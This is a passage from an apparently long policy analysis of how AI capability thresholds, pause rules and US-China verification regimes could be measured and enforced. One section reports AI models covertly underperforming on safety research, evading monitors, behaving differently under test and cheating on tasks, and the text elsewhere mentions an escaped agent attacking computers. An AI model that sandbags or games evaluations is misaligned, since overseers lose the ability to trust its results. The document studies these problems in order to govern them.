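Whether a company has met even a carefully worded threshold can depend on what it assesses. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's statements about it. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build, not by its current ones. In the system card for its Mythos 5.2 model, dated a day earlier, the company said it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

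Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of Anthropic's research. But a statute would have to specify whether the threshold applied to a model or to a company, and whether officials could rely on expected progress or only on what they had observed. Anthropic had little to lose by giving both answers, but if one of them had triggered a mandatory halt, its lawyers would have had a strong reason to prefer the other.

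### Combined scores

A regulator could avoid choosing particular dangers by using one number for overall capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which some pacing proposals would use, grew out of the work by Ho and colleagues. Their model predicts the score of AI model *m* on benchmark *b* as

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_*b* (*C_m* − *D_b*)).

Here *C_m* is the model's capability and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and α_*b* sets how steep it is. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the same scale covers easy and hard benchmarks, researchers can add new benchmarks when models get nearly everything right on the old ones.

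The method works well for following long trends, but a legal limit needs more precision. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes these estimates for three models released in late 2025:

| Model | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 149.0 to 157.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 |

A limit of 152 would have covered Google's and OpenAI's models and exempted Anthropic's. But 152 falls within all three models' ranges, so Google or OpenAI could have argued that its model was really below the limit.

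The score also depends on choices unrelated to the model. Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for the index on 4 November 2026. The new method was an improvement, but a revision like this could move a model across the limit overnight if a law were tied to the index. Congress could freeze one version, but that version would become outdated. The choice of benchmarks matters too. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. They also found that Claude models did better at coding, and worse on some tests involving images, than their overall scores predicted. A model could therefore be exceptionally good at hacking and still have an unremarkable score.

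A speed limit on AI progress would be even harder to base on such an index. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that there is no scale of AI capability on which each extra point always represents the same improvement. If so, a cap of ten points a year could be strict one year and lax the next.

Analysts can also disagree about how fast the score is rising. When Anthropic measured its Mythos Preview model on its own version of the index, progress had sped up 1.86-fold or 4.28-fold, depending on whether the analyst dated the change to Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, two models released a few months apart (Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives both calculations). When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which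 the pace had not changed. They recommend using it to prompt further investigation, but the false alarms would make it a poor basis for a fine.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it has had any further training. Laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss is a precise figure that developers already track. However, Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models gain from reinforcement learning, which is how they learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could stop at the agreed loss and continue making its models more capable this way, so loss limits would need to be combined with a second measure.

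### What METR's time horizons imply for rulemaking

The evaluator METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can do. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, they reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

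If that rate continued while an agency wrote a rule, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months:

| Time to write the rule | Growth | Horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | About 3 times | 86 hours, or two working weeks |
| 12 months | About 10 times | 270 hours, or seven working weeks |
| 24 months | About 100 times | 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work |

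These are extrapolations, and progress could slow or speed up. But rules on frontier AI have often taken about two years, so the problem would remain even if the trend weakened a good deal. At this rate, a threshold at 40 hours, a full working week, would be out of date in about two months. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department about six months just to set its first requirements.

The growth rate seems more reliable than any particular horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the same margin applies to the 3.6-month figure, horizons would grow 8- to 13-fold over 12 months. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long people need could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either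 direction.

A court would need to know the time horizon of one particular model, which is the less reliable number. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. If the legal limit had been 24 hours, an expert witness could not have told a judge with confidence whether the model exceeded it.

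Harder tasks narrow the range, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. A government can afford that, but it may not be able to find enough specialists every few months.

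The tasks used to measure an ability also have to resemble the dangerous work. METR's November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing new tests for AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-written designs useful, though they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below" a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the time horizon at which models complete 80% of tasks, based on either benchmark scores or internal data on real work. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

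METR's checkable tasks are probably a useful guide to the risk of cyberattacks, because a break-in clearly succeeds or fails and a model can try repeatedly. They are a weaker guide to whether AI can run a research programme. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the measured acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. A single time-horizon limit would therefore be too strict for some dangers and too lenient for others.

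### When a good result means little

A test shows only what a model did during that test. Someone who asks better questions or gives the model better tools may later find abilities that the test missed. Once a high score has legal consequences, a developer also has less reason to try hard to find out what its model can do.

Models can also distort the results, since some detect that they are being tested and behave differently. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this.

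Testers can look for such behaviour. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in the results, so that confidence depended partly on the developer's cooperation. A law can compel a company to answer questions and punish it for lying, but outsiders would still struggle to notice a carefully incomplete answer. Reading a model's reasoning also helps only as long as the reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

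In early 2026, Mowshowitz was pessimistic about company testing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he supported Anthropic's decision to release the model of that name, but warned that the company's process for such decisions was breaking down and might not give the right answer for the next major model.

Lawmakers can partly allow for the difficulty of measurement by treating a failed safety test as stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model helps testers design a working weapon, it has the dangerous ability, and that result should be enough to justify holding the model back. If it doesn't help, officials have learned only that these testers did not draw out the ability in the time they had. A law that automatically cleared any model that passed would give this weaker evidence too much weight.

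### How much AI research does AI do?

Several of the newest proposals, including bans on recursive self-improvement, depend on the share of AI research that AI performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first measure produced the company's estimate that AI led 26% of its research in August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a developer under a legal cap could lower its figure by changing the rating model or the definition of "led".

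Google DeepMind gave a different account in October 2026, reporting no significant speed-up in its AI progress even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, The News International reported.

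The two companies may really differ, but they are also measuring different things. Anthropic's 26% measures who does the work, while Google's October statement is about how fast the results improve. AI could do a lot of research without speeding it up much if every project still had to wait for a few people to choose what to try next. OpenAI's figures have the same limitation. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) cites the company's report that agent workdays per researcher rose elevenfold in five months, which measures how much the agents worked but not how much they achieved.

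METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but this finding did not settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Even the people who saw that evidence could interpret much of it in several plausible ways.

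*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of short posts by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a rival explanation. Progress in OpenAI's models sped up by a similar amount in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the speed-up. Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 might be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. A judge deciding whether AI had doubled the pace of research would have to choose between these explanations, with most of the best evidence under seal.

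Chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure. Under a plan in Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), companies would log every computing job and auditors would check how much of the total went to improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen think the basic method would not withstand companies trying to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) seek a definition that reasonable experts would mostly accept. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capabilities work, because missing some would do more harm than including too much. Some safety research would suffer as a result. The method also works the same way whether a person or an AI did the research, so regulators could slow the work down without having to determine which.

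### What could lawmakers write instead?

One remedy is to let an agency change the thresholds. The agency has to be able to lower them as well as raise them, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department only raise the 10^26 figure. Khan points out that each change to a binding requirement would still have to go through rulemaking, which is slow but makes it harder for the best-informed company to steer the agency.

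Congress could save some of that time by putting a schedule in the statute. For example, the threshold could start at 10^25 and fall sixfold each year unless the agency found that algorithms were improving more slowly. After three years it would be about 5 × 10^22, below even the lower tier of the EU's rules. That might cover many university projects and small companies, so the statute would also need to exempt developers below a minimum level of revenue or research spending. A developer just below that minimum could still use good algorithms to build something dangerous.

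Lawmakers could also impose a broad duty, such as a ban on using or releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk, and let experts judge each case. Like the broad standard in the House bills, such a duty would outlast any benchmark but leave developers unsure what the law allows. That uncertainty is a serious objection to sending anyone to prison for breaching the duty, but a weaker objection to a short order to hold a model back during an investigation, provided the developer can appeal.

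Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. An inspector inside a company might notice that engineers had stopped reading the code their agents wrote, which no benchmark would reveal. METR's experience suggests that giving evaluators access is not enough, because outsiders cannot assess evidence they haven't seen. A law could let companies keep secrets from competitors but require them to give the regulator an unredacted report. The government would then have to protect some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

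Ginns and colleagues would go further and regulate what AI researchers' tools are allowed to do, whatever their measured ability. All an AI system's actions would pass through a single gateway, ordinary software that records them and can stop them. Routine work would proceed at full speed, but a person would have to approve any change to how the next model is trained or tested. A monitoring model from another provider would report to an outside panel, and only a person on that panel could lift a freeze. The arrangement stopped three of five imagined incidents, all based on real experiments, before they took effect.

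Inspectors could then check whether a named person approved a particular change, without having to establish that the model was "superintelligent" or had doubled the pace of research. But the approval could become a formality, the monitors might share the research model's blind spots, and companies would have to let a competitor's system watch their most sensitive work.

The precision a measure needs depends on what happens to a company that exceeds the limit. If a compute threshold only requires a large developer to keep records and admit inspectors, a rough measure is enough, because covering a harmless model by mistake only creates some paperwork. A disputed benchmark score could justify closer inspection within days. To stop a model for months, officials should have to show a judge what the model did, how they tested it and why the company's safeguards were inadequate.

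## Could a pause be checked and enforced across borders?

An American pause would stop only the developers that American law can reach. If Chinese companies carried on, they could take the lead, and the delay might make nobody safer. Dario Amodei made this argument again on 6 December 2026, writing that the US industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try". *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停* (杨, 2026) reports that he thought a global pause was even less likely to last.

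Amodei considers a global slowdown more realistic. In his scenario, democracies would introduce controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. His claim that China would limit itself is a guess about Beijing's motives.

### Would a pause in one country hand over the lead?

The best Chinese models are probably six or seven months behind the American ones. Finke puts the gap at about seven months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US pause. By these estimates, a six-month American pause would use up most or all of the lead.

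However, a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (that is, to train their own models on the answers) and worse algorithms to steal. The economist Li Gan put this into a formula. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a follower's own research advances at speed *a*, and that copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

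*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

A follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so its progress slows. A follower that is six months behind and gets 80% of its progress from copying would need about 12 months to catch up. If copying supplied only half its progress, it would need about eight months.

Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers rely on copying. Gan worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimate that catching up would take about a year. The model can therefore be used to explain how a six-month lead could last that long, but it is not independent evidence that it would.

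China also has much less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and it leaves out smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's H100 chips into China. Still, a chip shortage would matter most once a Chinese company had caught up with the leading developers and could no longer progress by copying them.

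The way a country slows down matters too. In Gan's simulation of a race between two countries, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months at the start and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both pause. But requiring companies to wait before using new models for research raises the chance to 87%, and capping monthly risk raises it to 97%. Lifland and colleagues had suggested both kinds of rules for domestic use. In the simulation, these rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when models are most dangerous, and the follower catches up.

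Gan took the underlying risk from another group's scenario. All these figures also assume that whichever country finishes first ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, the chance of catastrophe is 94% if the leader pauses alone. The percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the warning about slowing down late seems sound.

The argument that China would catch up is strong against a long American pause but much weaker against a pause of a few months. Better security would also give the United States more time before China catches up. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying extends the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

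### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

China's published positions favour safety rules and shared development rather than a halt to training models. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which China issued in October 2023, calls for AI to stay under human control and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold back other countries. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and the government published an action plan that combines work on safety with wider use of AI.

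These positions suggest that China would want something in return for a cap on training, most obviously easier access to chips. That conflicts with Amodei's hope of using export controls to constrain China. The US government could keep the controls as pressure or offer to relax them in a deal, but tightening them indefinitely would leave it little to bargain with.

The US and Chinese governments have had modest contact over AI. Their officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments' hotline for AI incidents dates from September 2026. Officials could use it to explain, for example, that nobody ordered an escaped agent's attack on the other country's computers, but it doesn't let either government check what the other is training.

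Other governments may try to broker a larger agreement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, reportedly plans to use his country's 2027 G20 presidency to seek one on AI safety. Both Xi and President Trump, who has rejected global control of AI, would have to change their positions.

### What would an agreement contain?

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a 15-article agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people kept using existing AI. The United States and China would run it through an Executive Council, where either could veto a decision. A technical body would handle daily work and could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency.

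The first set of rules covers training:

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23, for further training of an older model | Prohibited |

The ban starts at a tenth of the Sanders-Casar bill's threshold for a pause. Developers of medium-sized models would have to show inspectors their code and data, and could use only methods on an approved list.

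To make these limits hard to evade, the agreement would control chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and place it in a declared facility. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24, which a cluster of 100,000 could reach in under three hours.

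Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of a machine needed to make them. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to outsiders. This would give China a reason to join, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement.

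The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms weaken any compute limit. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a training run of 10^22 operations, which needs no approval, would match today's run of 10^24 in a little over four years. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would take about two and a half years. The agreement would prohibit or monitor work on more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

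### Who would stop a cheat?

A country would have 24 hours to open a suspicious site to inspectors. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and the other side would still have satellites and spies, but the veto seems a serious flaw in a system meant for countries that don't trust each other. The simplest remedy would be to deny the country under suspicion a vote on the inspection.

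Penalties would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or attack data centres, including those in countries that had never joined. The other members would agree not to retaliate. This threat might deter a small state, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to believe that either would bomb the other's data centres over a disputed training run. The more credible penalty between them is that if one broke the agreement, the other would resume its own development.

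A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, three times the notice Finke recommends. It would first have to disable its large chip clusters or move them abroad. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to leaving are hard to enforce, and give the example of North Korea, which left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty despite sanctions.

Since neither government is ready to sign all this, Scher and colleagues describe one possible route in six stages:

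1. The two governments issue a joint declaration and promise not to strike first with AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems, and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments work on alignment, misuse and social disruption.
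6. Countries put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence safely.

The hotline resembles the secure channels in this plan. Advance notice of large training runs would be a sensible next step, because it would require little from either country and give both practice at checking each other's reports.

The draft agreement could fail in several ways. A country might not join, or a member might run a secret project. Researchers might find an approach to AI that needs few chips. A country that openly abandoned the agreement could move quickly, because the agreement leaves existing chips in place. Governments could also misuse the monitoring to control their citizens, though Scher and colleagues think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

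Delay may already have weakened the plan. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it would work if governments adopted it then, because it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much. AI now does a growing share of that research, so an agreement would need to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. Scher and colleagues expected such controls to be more intrusive.

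### How could inspectors check the chips?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared uses of AI chips are genuine and within the rules. They must also establish that there are no undeclared uses, in either known or hidden data centres.

Larger hidden data centres are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a site with about 10,000 H100 chips from its buildings and power supply. They are unsure whether agencies could find a site with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

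Inspectors could account for the chips' time in a known data centre. The operator would declare every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample to check that the results matched. They would then check whether the unexplained time was long enough for a prohibited training run.

A limit as low as 10^24 operations leaves very little room for error in the accounting. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a prohibited run takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so an operator could hide the run in 0.4% of them. A higher limit would make the accounting easier but also permit more capable models.

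Another method limits the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest linking perhaps 128 chips closely while allowing only a slow connection to chips outside the group. The group could still produce text efficiently but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the company's code.

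Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Each layer, if complete, might detect violations on its own, and together the layers would compensate for failures in any one of them.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | Technical problems remain, and countries may need new chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Engineers could add them to existing chips but must first develop and test them |
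| Analog sensors | Instruments measure power use and similar signals, to compare with declared work | Needs development, and secure sites for rerunning jobs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through protected channels | Ready to set up |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Simple, but people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Agencies already do this, but outsiders cannot easily check their claims |

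The methods that depend on people are closest to ready, and the more precise technical ones need work. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for ideal security features inside chips.

Governments wouldn't have to wait for all of this. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for technology. Inspectors could start by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Under the draft agreement, a country would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. This rule is harsh, but it would give companies a strong reason to help develop better verification methods. Domestic regulators could use many of the same tools, so governments have good reason to pay for them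 even if no treaty is near.

### Why is research harder to monitor than a data centre?

A large data centre needs land, electricity and thousands of chips, but a researcher can test an idea with only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made around half of the advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small, and the draft agreement wouldn't require owners to declare them.

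Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster, which inspectors are more likely to notice. The small number of people with the right skills, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, also makes the task more manageable. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut the effort going into it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

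AI systems that can do research would remove much of the second advantage. Inspectors can interview human scientists and notice when one disappears from public life. A secret project could instead run as many copies of an AI system as its chips allow, with no risk that they would defect to another country. Scher notes that close monitoring of AI systems at least raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

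Scher lists 28 measures that might help verify a pause. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies look most useful for detecting secret projects, and governments could start using both soon. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010, which offers a model for rewards. An AI agreement might also need to offer asylum to informants and their families.

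Scher favours using AI to review the code of known companies. The AI could flag forbidden experiments without showing trade secrets to a foreign inspector, but it would be hard to prove that a company had submitted all its code and that the AI had reviewed it correctly.

Inspectors could also examine the code for each training run on a large monitored cluster. If a secret team invented a better training method on a few chips, it would need many more to get the full benefit. If it used a declared data centre, inspectors might notice the unfamiliar method. Inspections wouldn't catch a team with its own large, hidden cluster, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

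An authoritarian government could easily use some of these measures against its critics, including monitoring researchers' work computers and reviewing papers before publication. It would be sensible to begin with whistleblower protection and chip inspections, and to restrict research only as far as the agreement requires.

### How long could both countries keep their word?

Since no system would catch every secret project, an agreement depends on whether cheating is worth the risk. Gan models this as a game between two countries that have both paused. Each receives one of four payoffs, before the cost of monitoring:

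| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances, and the other fails to respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both advance | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever the other does. Advancing raises its payoff by 0.7 if the other country pauses and by 0.4 if the other has already resumed development. Both therefore race and get 1.0, though each would get 2.5 if both paused.

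Monitoring can change this. Suppose inspectors detect cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the victim has a response window of *w* months before the cheat's advantage becomes decisive. The chance that inspectors miss the cheat for the whole window is *e*^(−*mw*). If they find it in time, the other country resumes development and the cheat gets only 1.0. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

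2.5 ≥ 1.0 × (1 − *e*^(−*mw*)) + 3.2 × *e*^(−*mw*),

which means that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Countries will also pay only so much for it. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27*m* for each country, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. More generally, call the payoff from successful cheating *T*, from mutual restraint *C* and from a race *R*, and let *η* be the cost of each unit of monitoring. Two identical countries can sustain cooperation if

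ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*.

Cooperation requires that the monitoring needed to deter cheating not exceed the most a country will pay for. If the countries differ, the higher of their monitoring requirements must not exceed the lower of their spending limits. With Gan's numbers, cooperation needs a window of at least 6.9 months.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating in the second year has far more computing power than one that starts on the first day. It therefore reaches the leader's frozen position sooner:

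| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Will both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the two countries can no longer sustain the agreement. That date rests on these assumptions:

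- Computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause.
- The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a halted leader.
- The follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats.
- A country resumes development as soon as it learns of cheating.
- The planned pause lasts 36 months, and the payoffs and monitoring cost stay fixed. Gan chose them as illustrations, without evidence about how real governments value these outcomes.
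- Overtaking the leader's frozen position is decisive, although in Gan's scenario the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses top experts in every field.

Changing one assumption can move the date a long way:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
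| The follower's time to respond also shrinks as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

An agreement can become less stable while the visible gap between the countries stays the same. This result is more useful than the 18.9-month figure, which is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. It points to a risk in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years.

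Gan's test may also be too easy to pass. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring gives only a 32% chance of detecting cheating in time. This deters a government with the payoffs Gan assumes, but a more reckless one that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take almost three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Governments that feared extinction would presumably pay more, but they might also hesitate to restart a race after catching the other side cheating, which would make their threat to do so less credible.

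Gan treats the growth in computing power as given, but an agreement could restrain it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council limit chip production and would restrict research into better chips. If computing power stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would stop shrinking. The leader's window depends on how fast the follower adds chips, so Senator Slotkin's proposed halt on new data centres would make more sense as part of a deal with China than as a measure the United States takes alone.
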